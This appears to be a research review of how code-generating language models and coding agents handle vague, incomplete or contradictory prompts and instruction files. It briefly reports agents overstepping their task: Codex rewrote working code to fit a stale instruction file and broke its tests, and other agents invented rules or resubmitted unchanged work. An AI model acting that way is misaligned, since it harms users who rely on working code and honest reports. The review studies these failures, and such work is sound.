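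The weakened MBPP descriptions come from *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi et al., 2025). GPT-4 rewrote each description in three ways, and five researchers reviewed the results. One original task is to get the n smallest items from a dataset. The incomplete version describes a function "to get items from a dataset", and the ambiguous one describes a function "to select the smallest of a data group". The contradictory version specifies the n smallest items but also includes an instruction to return only one.

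With the original descriptions, detrimental collapse affected about 3% or slightly more of HumanEval tasks, 10–16% of MBPP tasks and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench tasks, depending on the model. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini with ten programs per task, where "wrong" means that none of the ten passed all the tests.

| Tasks | Original description: all alike and wrong | Weakened description: all alike | Weakened description: all alike and wrong |
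|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, underspecified | 3.0% | 76.2% | 11.0% |
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11.1% | 50.3% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11.1% | 56.1% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.1% | 57.1% | 49.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 32.4% | 53.3% | 31.9% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the chance that a unanimous answer was wrong. This was about one in seven on the weakened HumanEval tasks, nearly one in two on the ambiguous MBPP tasks and 87% on the contradictory ones. Agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how good the description is. The chance was lowest on HumanEval probably because its weakened descriptions still included input-output examples.

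Weakening the MBPP descriptions raised the rate of detrimental collapse in all three models, by a factor of 1.45 to 5.53, to between 23% and 55% of tasks. Disagreement between samples also rose, by a factor of 2.79 on average. The expectation that ambiguity makes samples disagree is thus correct on average but fails on a large share of individual tasks. The average rise in disagreement also explains why Yang and colleagues, who tested models on 1,304 tasks with deliberately ambiguous descriptions, reported that models frequently wrote incompatible programs for the same request.

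Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more of the weakened MBPP tasks than GPT-4.1-mini, but it also collapsed on more of them (60–66% compared with 50–57%). Generating more programs did little to help find the intended one. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, Claude wrote at least one correct program for 50.7% of tasks in ten attempts and for 52.1% in 25. With the original descriptions, 25 attempts produced a correct program for about 85% of tasks. The figures for Qwen3 are less reliable, because its pass rates on the incomplete descriptions match GPT-4.1-mini's exactly at all four sample sizes, which looks like a copying error.

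The rates for ten samples may also be somewhat too high, because the samples do not look fully independent. After five samples on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, Claude's programs all agreed on 86.5% of tasks. If the samples were independent, the chance of ten agreeing on a task would be roughly the square of the chance of five agreeing, so at least about 75% of tasks should still have shown agreement after ten, but only 59.8% did. Richter and Papadakis mention that model providers may reuse stored responses, which would make samples more alike, so they spread their requests over several sessions and accounts. The results for 25 samples are more reliable. With that many samples, Claude still collapsed on 53–62% of the weakened MBPP tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini still showed detrimental collapse on 8.5% of the original MBPP tasks.

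Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, requires no extra resources. For GPT-4.1-mini, increasing it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3% on MBPP and from 38.5% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench.

### What clarifying questions miss

To find out how much this matters in practice, Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations in the style of ClarifyGPT. GPT-4.1-mini wrote up to ten programs and asked a question if they behaved differently. A second language model, which had access to the correct program, answered in place of a user. This repeated until all the programs behaved the same way.

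| Tasks | Weakened description, no questions | Weakened description, with questions | Original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, underspecified | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

The questions raised pass rates a good deal on HumanEval and on two of the three MBPP versions. But on 11% to 49.7% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, the system returned a wrong program without asking a question, because all the samples agreed. These tasks made up 43% to 66% of all final failures.

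The remaining failures happened after at least one question. ClarifyGPT bases its questions only on differences between the programs. If two programs reflect the same misreading of the request and differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists. After the answer, the programs agree but still contain the shared mistake. Because the conversation ends only when all the programs agree, every task that still fails at the end is a detrimental collapse, even if the programs disagreed at first.

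Asking a model directly whether a request is clear doesn't rely on disagreement between its outputs, but it has not worked well. Larbi and colleagues had seven models sort 300 original and 300 weakened descriptions into clear and unclear. The best result was a correlation coefficient of 0.47, where 1 is perfect sorting and 0 is guessing. The models Yang and colleagues tested flagged most ambiguous requests, but they also flagged many clear ones and usually could not identify the source of the ambiguity.

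### Ambiguity or inability

A consistently wrong program does not prove that the request was ambiguous, because the study's measure of detrimental collapse also counts clear requests on which the model makes the same programming mistake each time. Results on LiveCodeBench suggest that such repeated mistakes are common. It has the hardest problems and the highest rate of detrimental collapse. If ambiguity were the main cause there, weakening the descriptions should have raised the rate, but the rate stayed the same or fell slightly.

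The cause is also uncertain for many of the original MBPP tasks. Richter and Papadakis name a dozen tasks, including task 294, with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, but 11% of the benchmark is about 42 tasks. Some of the others may also be ambiguous, and some may have been too hard for the model.

The weakened MBPP tasks provide better evidence that the wording matters, because the same models attempted the same tasks and only the description changed. But some of these descriptions are too vague or contradictory for a model to answer reliably. Nobody who reads "get items from a dataset" could infer that the user wants the n smallest, and no program can return both several items and only one. We can learn little about a model's skill from a wrong answer to such a request. It is more troubling that the model often settled on one guess without indicating that it was guessing.

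All the tasks are small, self-contained Python problems, and developers have since replaced the three models with stronger ones. Stronger models should repeat fewer programming mistakes, which would probably reduce detrimental collapse on LiveCodeBench. They would probably improve less on ambiguous descriptions like that of task 294. In a larger project, the surrounding code might supply the missing information, but the request could also leave more choices open, and sampling whole projects repeatedly would take far more compute.

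### What disagreement still reveals

These results do not undermine the use of disagreement as a warning. Valentin and colleagues prove that disagreement between samples always implies error. Let E be the probability that a sampled program returns the wrong output for a randomly chosen input, and let I be the probability that two sampled programs return different outputs for it. If the outputs differ, at least one must be wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2E, and therefore

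I ≤ 2E.

If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, for example, their average error rate must be at least 10%. The argument also covers ambiguous requests, provided the user wants one definite behaviour, since two programs that behave differently cannot both match it.

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure on 16 models, with ten programs per task. A model's programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where it made any errors, and on 66% of such HumanEval tasks. There were no false alarms, because the measure's definition rules them out. The measure also ranked the models in nearly the same order as their pass rates did, so it may be useful for comparing models without reference solutions.

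Agreement was also informative, though much less conclusive. On MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error rate was 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, it was 5% compared with 11%. A user who sees ten matching programs therefore has some reason for confidence, but still needs a test or an example that does not come from the model. *ExeCRE* (2026) refines this signal by estimating how reliable each candidate program is from the pattern of agreement over many inputs.

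The same limit appears outside programming. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied repeated answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. They scored how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones at 0.61 to 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sampling from several models does not fully avoid the problem, because their mistakes overlap. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

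## Adding and removing detail in the prompt

Repeated samples can all share the same misreading of the prompt, so a user who wants a different program usually has to change it. Doing this deliberately is called prompt engineering. Researchers can test any advice about it by changing the prompt while keeping the model, tasks and tests fixed, and measuring whether the pass rate changes. The most common advice is to add detail, which experiments support in some settings but not in others.

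### What each technique adds

Input-output examples and edge cases both narrow down what the program must do. When the task was to remove duplicates from a list, a single example was enough to exclude one of the two readings. An edge case specifies the result for an unusual input that ordinary examples miss. For instance, it can show whether 2 and 2.0 count as the same number.

A stepwise plan describes the method, which here is to count how often each number occurs, then go through the list and keep the numbers with a count of one. This plan also resolves the ambiguity, but plans are most useful when the request is clear and the model cannot find a method, though writing one requires the user to do part of the programming.

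In automatic prompt search, software generates many versions of a prompt, runs the model on each and keeps the version with the best score. The score is the only source of new information about what the user wants, so someone has to supply tests or other checks before the search starts. These checks already form a partial specification.

### From a bare signature to a full description

*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) tested the advice to add detail with a method called PartialOrderEval, which replaces each benchmark problem's single prompt with 41. The shortest contains only the function's signature (its name and inputs) and any supporting code. For the longest, GPT-4.1 described the reference solution step by step. The other 39 are reduced versions of this description: seven summaries of 10 to 200 words, 16 random selections of its paragraphs, and 16 versions with a block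 of sentences missing. The prompts are only partially ordered by detail because two that keep different halves of the description cannot be ranked.

Zi and colleagues tested the hypothesis that adding detail to a prompt never lowers the expected pass rate. They used eight open models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were the HumanEval problems and 120 C++ problems from ParEval, a scientific computing benchmark. Half of the ParEval problems require OpenMP, a tool for dividing work among processor cores. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

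| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval with OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| 200-word summary | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full description | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| The benchmark's own prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |

More detail generally helped, but the useful amount differed between benchmarks. On HumanEval, the model already reached 86.0% with 100-word summaries. Its pass rate fell from 92.1% to 86.0% with the full description, a difference of ten problems, and Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may distract the model. On the OpenMP problems, the pass rate was still rising at 200 words. On the ParEval problems without OpenMP, it rose from 80.0% with the original prompt to 98.3% with the full description.

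These gains do not show that the original ParEval prompts were ambiguous. One prompt requests the prefix sum of a list, in which each number is the total of all the numbers so far, and gives the example [1, 7, 4, 6, 6, 2] → [1, 8, 12, 18, 24, 26], which leaves little doubt about the intended result. A 25-word summary from the study describes how to compute it: divide the list into chunks, add up each chunk in parallel, then adjust each chunk by the total of the chunks before it. Here the extra detail makes up for the model's lack of skill in parallel programming.

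The full descriptions are also better than most users could write, because GPT-4.1 had access to the answer when it wrote them. For 25 of the ParEval problems, the researchers edited or regenerated the description until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could reliably solve the problem with it. That model's near-perfect scores therefore partly result from how the researchers built the prompts.

To find out which kinds of detail mattered, Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the content of every summary. Nearly all the summaries stated the goal of the task, even at ten words. Longer ones more often described the core behaviour, the format of inputs and outputs, edge cases, and the steps of the implementation. Pass rates rose along with these details, so the details are plausible causes of the improvement. But the researchers did not remove one kind of detail at a time to test its effect, and they leave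 that for later work.

### When removing detail helps

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) started from complete prompts and used GPT-5 mini to make them worse. The model altered the descriptions of the HumanEval problems and of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems in up to three ways, by replacing precise words and names with vaguer ones, deleting a single requirement, or adding typing and formatting errors. Ten models, from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote one program for each original prompt and each of the 3,651 altered prompts.

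On HumanEval, vaguer wording lowered the pass rate by 7.1 points on average, and deleting a requirement lowered it by 11.8. On LiveCodeBench the average drops were only 0.2 and 0.9 points, but many programs went from passing to failing or from failing to passing. The table adds up the results of all ten models, counting a program as fixed if it failed with the original prompt and passed with the altered one.

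| Benchmark and change | Fixed | Broken | Fixed ÷ broken, average over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, vaguer wording | 79 | 195 | 0.40 |
| HumanEval, deleted requirement | 47 | 240 | 0.20 |
| LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording | 411 | 430 | 0.99 |
| LiveCodeBench, deleted requirement | 294 | 387 | 0.89 |

The average ratio of 0.89 fixes per breakage understates the harm from the deletions, because one weaker model, StarCoder2-15B, raised it by having twice as many fixes as breakages. The ratio of total fixes to total breakages was 0.76. GPT-5 mini, the strongest model in the study, lost 4.0 points.

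Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy. A HumanEval prompt is a signature and a short docstring. A LiveCodeBench prompt has a long description, a list of constraints, an input format and several worked examples, and these parts partly repeat each other. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", the problem has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum as small as one likes. But the prompt still includes an example with n = 5, k = 4 and the answer 18, which is the sum of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. A capable model can infer the missing condition from this example.

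Redundancy explains why a deletion might do no harm, but not why it would help. For that, Akli and colleagues examined individual cases. In one of them, roads of given lengths connect a number of cities without forming any loops, and the program must find the length of the shortest trip that visits every city. A trip that returned to its start would use each road twice. This trip can end anywhere, so it saves the way back, and it saves most if it starts and ends at the two cities that are farthest apart. The answer is therefore

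2 × (total length of all roads) − (distance between the two farthest cities).

Suppose three roads of lengths 2, 3 and 4 meet in one city. Their total length is 9, and the farthest cities are 3 + 4 = 7 apart. The answer is twice the total minus that distance, or 18 − 7 = 11. With the original prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest distance, which gives 18 − 4 = 14. The study reports these two results for the problem's sample input.

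The altered prompt omitted one line, which limited the length of each road to between 1 and 10⁹ and has no bearing on the method. Without that line, the model wrote a program that finds the city farthest from an arbitrary start, then the city farthest from that one. The formula needs the distance between these two cities, and the program passed all the tests.

Akli and colleagues think the numeric limit, next to a warning about overflow in the sample, led the model to recall a shortcut that came from other problems and did not fit this one. They call such details retrieval cues. In another case, the task was to exchange each country's currency for the next country's and end up with as much of the last currency as possible. The model's program worked backwards from the last country, so the proceeds of one exchange never reached the next. After "resource" replaced "currency" in the prompt,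 the program worked forwards and passed. This explanation fits the account of Codex in which everything in a prompt, including details added only for completeness, is evidence about the code that follows.

Claude Sonnet 4 got 54 programs right only after part of the prompt was deleted. The researchers attribute 19 of the initial failures to a constraint that had suggested the wrong algorithm. In another 21, the algorithm was already right, but the model had read the input in the wrong format.

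These explanations are plausible for single cases, but the evidence that misleading cues are common is weak. Akli and colleagues found 69 LiveCodeBench tasks where vaguer wording fixed the programs of at least two models, including 33 where it broke no model's program. If each model's fixes had fallen on tasks at random, about 58 tasks would still have had fixes in at least two models. Deleting requirements fixed the programs of at least two models on 27 tasks, compared with about 31 expected by chance.

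Typing and formatting errors are a useful comparison because they do not remove any cue. The study's totals imply that these errors fixed 296 LiveCodeBench programs and broke 338, so they fixed about as many as the deletions did. Many of these fixes and failures therefore probably come from tasks that a model can barely solve, where any small edit to the prompt may change the result. The researchers ran each prompt only once per model. Repeated runs with the suspicious line removed, restored and reworded could show whether that line caused the mistake. The researchers describe their study as exploratory and leave such experiments to others.

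### Stating every requirement at once

Users also leave things out because they expect the model to fill them in sensibly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works for 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. None of these tasks is code generation, so the figures may not carry over to programs. But the study has the advantage of checking each requirement separately, whereas a pass rate only shows whether a program met all the tested ones.

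Each prompt in the main experiment stated 10 of the 20 requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were much better at guessing format requirements (70.7%) than conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning about the weather when it matters. On average, leaving out a requirement lowered compliance by 22.6 percentage points.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so after its developer updates it. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. Compliance with unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Given the same prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that is easy to skim. People who rely on a model's defaults may not notice such a change until something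 goes wrong, because they have no reason to check a requirement they never wrote down.

The models met each requirement less reliably as the prompt listed more of them, which limits the benefit of stating everything. When the prompt contained one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 79.7%. Some requirements conflict, as when one formatting rule leaves no room for another. Compliance with others fell without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples dropped by 81.3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

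Even if a model is likely to meet each requirement, it may be unlikely to meet all of them. If it meets each of n requirements with probability p, and its failures are independent, it meets all n with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.85 and n = 19, this is about 5%. This probability matters more than the average share of requirements met, because a program usually has to meet all of its requirements to be useful.

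Yang and colleagues then used automatic search to decide which requirements to state. They represent a prompt as a list r = (r₁, …, rₙ), in which rᵢ is 1 if the prompt states requirement i and 0 if it does not. The search looks for

r* = argmax f(r),

where f(r) is the average compliance with all the requirements, stated or not. With 19 requirements there are 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, possible prompts. The search tries only nine, using the results so far to choose the next. On Llama 3.3 this raised compliance by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by 41–45%, mostly by dropping requirements that the model met anyway.

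Another method rewrote the whole prompt and scored each version against the individual requirements, which raised compliance by 5.8 points. It brought no consistent gain when a language model instead gave each output an overall score from 1 to 10. On a website-building task, rewriting with separate scores for each requirement raised compliance from 44.1% to 53.5%. Searching for the best subset raised it to 47.4% with a prompt less than a third as long as the original.

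### Longer lists and newer models

Newer models can follow longer lists of rules, but they still have limits. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as words to include or avoid. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
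|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

A model can score zero and still follow most of the rules, because a single broken rule fails the whole essay. If failures are independent, a model that follows each of 40 rules 96.5% of the time produces a perfect essay only 24% of the time, which is about Claude Sonnet 5's result. Writing essays with prescribed words is also very different from programming, so these scores may not apply to code. Still, if a user gives 80 rules, the model will probably break at least one, and nothing in the output will show which.

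Kutomanov (2026) tried to measure this limit in *Instruction Capacity*. The task was to replace certain words in a meaningless text, with one rule per word, so that all the rules were equally hard and independent. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19. The limit therefore depends on how often the rules apply, even for one model and one kind of instruction. Kutomanov also cites an earlier study in which the best of 20 models included only 68% of the 500 words a prompt required.

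### Instruction files for coding agents

Users of coding agents often keep their standing instructions in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and many other agents read AGENTS.md. These files typically describe the project, its tools and its conventions, so they should supply what a short request leaves out.

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md have not, on average, made agents solve more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance, and files the agents generated themselves lowered it by 2 points. The generated files also raised costs by 20–23%, because the agents searched more, ran more tests and reasoned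 for longer.

The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, so they were not simply ignoring the files. A better explanation is that the files contained little that these tasks required. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite every task description to make it precise, which left little ambiguity for an instruction file to clear up. The tests checked only what the program did, so following the project's conventions earned no credit.

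*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one. OpenAI's Codex, an agent with the same name as the 2021 model, succeeded in 58.8% without a file and 56.9% with one. Khatri also examined attempts that had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent had built the right optimisation but introduced an error, and in another it had chosen an unsuitable design. No fact about the project would have fixed either attempt. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this file, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished in about a quarter less time, though this comparison covers only five tasks.

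Such files can also do harm when they are out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects whose instruction files conflicted with the existing code. In some, the file required progress messages through Python's `print` function while every module used the `logging` library. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

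This looks like the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found, where agents copied flaws from neighbouring code, but in that case no instruction had ruled the flaws out. Xu and Wu point out that the agent's software presents the file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that hidden text in a web page or a file cannot take control of the agent.

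Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to give existing code priority over documentation and to report any inconsistencies. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed. This is an improvement only if the code is right and the file is wrong. A team that has written down a new convention but not yet converted its old code would want the agent to follow the file. In that case, the added sentence would presumably lead to the wrong program just as reliably.

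### The person who writes the prompt

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) tested whether good writers get the best programs, as they should if only the wording of prompts mattered. The study took place at ETH Zürich with 100 students from several universities. In vibe coding, the user describes a program in ordinary language, tries it out and requests changes without reading the code. The students received sample applications, wrote prompts to reproduce them, and refined the results. A human grader scored the finished applications. The students also took tests of writing, computer science and general reasoning.

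Both skills predicted the score, with a correlation of 0.39 for computer-science achievement and 0.29 for writing. Individually, they account for about 15% and 8% of the variation in scores (the squares of the correlations). When the researchers considered the two together, computer science contributed roughly twice as much as writing. It also remained a significant predictor after they controlled for general reasoning.

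The students never saw any code, so the advantage did not come from reading or repairing it. Perhaps students who know how programs work are better at noticing what a description must specify, such as what happens when someone clicks a button twice. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite support for this from Lucchetti and colleagues, who analysed beginners' prompts and found that the information in a prompt predicted success better than its technical vocabulary. Rewording a prompt without adding information rarely helped, though wrong words did matter if they changed the meaning, as when a student wrote "print" instead of "return".

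The ETH study is correlational, so it does not show that a course in either subject would improve results. The students also had a finished application to describe. Someone with only a vague idea for a program has to decide what it should do as well as describe it, and may need different skills.

### Why no general recipe exists

A model may obey one wording of an instruction more often than another, even when both demand the same thing. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the instruction files of 86 tasks, requiring a certain comment below the first line of every Python function that the agent adds or changes. They worded it as a direct instruction, an instruction with a reason, a condition ("if you add or modify a Python function...") and a prohibition. The table shows how often every affected function in a session had the comment.

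| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Adding a reason made no real difference to compliance in Claude Opus 5, lowered it in Claude Sonnet 5 and tripled it in gpt-oss-120b. The conditional wording did worse than both the direct wording and the wording with a reason in every model, though the difference for Qwen3-Coder-Next was too small to be meaningful. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only four sentences, one of each type, and one rather artificial rule, so the results may not hold for conditions or prohibitions in general. The two open models also ran in a different harness from the Claude models, which may have contributed to their low scores.

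The effects of other presentation choices also vary by model. In Eliav's tests, moving 160 rules from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude and Gemini models complied better with constraints placed late in the prompt, while several other model families did not. According to *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), rewriting the instructions once before use helps smaller models but is unnecessary for the best ones.

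A sentence in a prompt can affect the program in two ways. First, it can rule out programs the user does not want, if the task and the rest of the prompt have not already done so. In the duplicates task, for instance, an example rules out nothing more if the description already specifies the correct behaviour. Second, it can change which of the remaining programs the model is likely to write. This effect depends on the model's training, which the user cannot inspect. Prompt recipes mostly concern the second effect, so they go out of date when the model changes. Information that rules out a wrong program should stay useful for longer, provided the model takes it into account.

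Users can test what works for their own model and tasks, but they need more than a handful of trials. Khatri calculated that it takes about 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in an agent's success rate. Few people who adjust a prompt have that many tasks with reliable tests, and repeating the same few tasks hardly helps because most of the variation is between tasks.

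## Requirements that the request leaves out

Users can only state the requirements they know about. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout that keeps timing out. The user asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a module that simply pays again will charge many customers twice.

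Someone who wants duplicates removed can usually say which result they meant once they see both. In the payment case, however, if the agent asked whether to pay again after a time-out, the user would probably say yes, because they haven't studied the logs containing the information that would change their mind.

### Stated, inferred and true requirements

Liu and colleagues call the requirements in the user's request the stated requirements. The true requirements are those the finished program must meet for the project to work. The inferred requirements are the agent's current estimate of the true ones, which it can revise as it reads files and runs experiments. In the payment case, the user states that the module should retry a payment after a time-out. Charging each order exactly once is also a true requirement, which an agent can infer from the logs.

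Each true requirement is a function rᵢ that returns 1 if the finished project x meets it and 0 if it does not. The agent succeeds if the product of all of them is 1:

U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

The product is zero if any requirement is unmet. For example, a retry module that recovers from time-outs but charges customers twice scores 1 × 0 = 0. The formula does not include the stated requirements, so an agent can follow the request exactly and still fail, or succeed despite departing from its literal wording.

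An agent may find a missing requirement in the project before it delivers anything. If it doesn't, the user learns of it after the damage is done, for example when customers complain about double charges, and adds it to the next request. Liu and colleagues use "outcome alignment" for the ability to meet all the true requirements while the request is still incomplete.

The formula assumes that the project determines the true requirements in advance. This is reasonable for a requirement to prevent double charges, which hardly any business would want, but less so for requirements that depend on the user's preferences, such as how long a customer should wait before the checkout times out.

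### How often first requests are incomplete

Liu and colleagues measured how common such gaps are in 100 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The sessions had about 17 user messages each. In 56% of them, the first request omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators also examined the later messages in these sessions that added or changed a requirement, and judged that in 52% of cases the agent could have worked out the requirement before the user mentioned it.

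That figure may overstate how many of the missing requirements an agent could have inferred at the start, because the annotators also counted evidence that emerged during the session, such as error messages and the results of earlier attempts. They also knew what the user went on to ask for, which tends to make a requirement look more obvious. Still, the analysis suggests that agents miss many requirements they could have found, and that about half of the additions had to come from the user.

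### Testing whether agents find the missing requirements

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as measuring a device or running a machine-learning experiment. Each task has five true requirements. AI agents turned fully specified tasks into incomplete ones by inventing a project owner who understands only part of the problem and may be wrong about its cause. Human experts then checked that the project's code, records or test runs revealed every unstated requirement. The owner's first request covers none of the requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

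In one task, the owner wants a program that checks every night whether any service's settings have changed. It should produce a list of changes for the duty operator and a compliance figure for a Monday meeting. One of the five requirements is that settings reported in a different order count as unchanged, and the owner explains this in the request. The owner doesn't mention that a problem lasting several nights should keep a single entry in the list, but the recorded runs show this.

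Liu and colleagues tested agents under three conditions. In the literal condition, the agent gets the incomplete request and is told to treat it as the complete specification. In the partial condition, it gets the same request but is told to treat the owner's messages as evidence and to investigate the project. In the full condition, it gets a complete specification with the same instructions as in the partial condition.

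The agent has one attempt in the full condition and up to four in the others. After a failed attempt, a language model playing the owner describes one visible consequence, such as a double charge, and says what needs to change. The owner never sees the list of requirements. The table shows how often five of the models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first attempt | Partial, first attempt | Partial, within four attempts | Full, one attempt |
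|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

The study covered eight frontier models, none of them from Anthropic. Replacing the full specification with the partial request lowered their first-attempt success rates by 53 to 67 percentage points. The models could do most of the tasks when given all the requirements, so the drop came mainly from failing to find the missing ones.

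Telling the models to treat the request as evidence raised the average share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 points compared with telling them to execute it literally. The rate of complete success rose by only about 2 to 19 points, because missing a single requirement counts as failure. A user could expect smaller gains from adding such an instruction to an ordinary prompt, because the literal condition explicitly forbade the models to infer requirements from the project's records or to repair anything the owner had not mentioned. Few users would impose such a ban, and Liu and colleagues did not test the models without either instruction.

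The models kept more of their score on the software tasks. On their first attempt with the partial request, they earned 56–81% of their full-specification score, compared with 30–66% on the research tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that an unmet software requirement often shows up when the agent runs the program. An unmet research requirement, such as a missing control, causes no error, so the agent has to find it by reading.

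### Why the evidence goes unused

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts from the partial condition, including some by four small open models. In 72 of them, the main problem was how the agent handled evidence. In 25, the agent made up its own rule and kept to it, although the project documented a different one. In another 21, it ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it. Only 10 resembled the payment case, in which the agent builds what the owner mistakenly believes is needed, even though the records contradict that belief. Agents thus had more trouble drawing the right conclusion from the project than resisting the owner's mistakes.

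After the owner complained, the frontier models fixed 45% of the reported problems by the next attempt and another 15% by the one after, but 40% remained unfixed. With a full specification, the same models met 84% of the requirements behind these unfixed problems. In one task, the owner reports that the program did not return its network connection for reuse after a response ended. The underlying rule also covers responses that fail and responses that the caller abandons halfway. An agent that repairs and tests only the reported case can pass its own tests and stop while the other two cases still fail.

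The nightly settings check shows how much models differ in this respect. GPT-5.6 Luna met one of the five requirements on its first attempt and all five by its fourth. When the owner complained about duplicate entries, it adopted the project's own rules for records, which also satisfied a requirement the owner had never mentioned. GPT-5.6 Sol met two requirements on its first attempt and never met more. It removed the symptom described in the first complaint, then twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

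Making the agent investigate before editing did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues gave three models a plan mode, in which the agent could read, experiment and ask questions but not edit anything until it had written a plan. Plan mode raised none of the models' success rates and lowered two. The agents often stopped exploring too early, then carried out a plan that omitted some of the requirements.

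A more specific instruction may work better. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, a 2026 paper on tasks with long background material, found that only 23.3% of the requirements could be inferred from the user's question alone, while 95.5% could be traced to the material. When explicitly told to extract requirements, the model recovered 94.4% of a held-out set. TiGanEval's requirements are probably harder to extract, because its builders removed any text that stated them.

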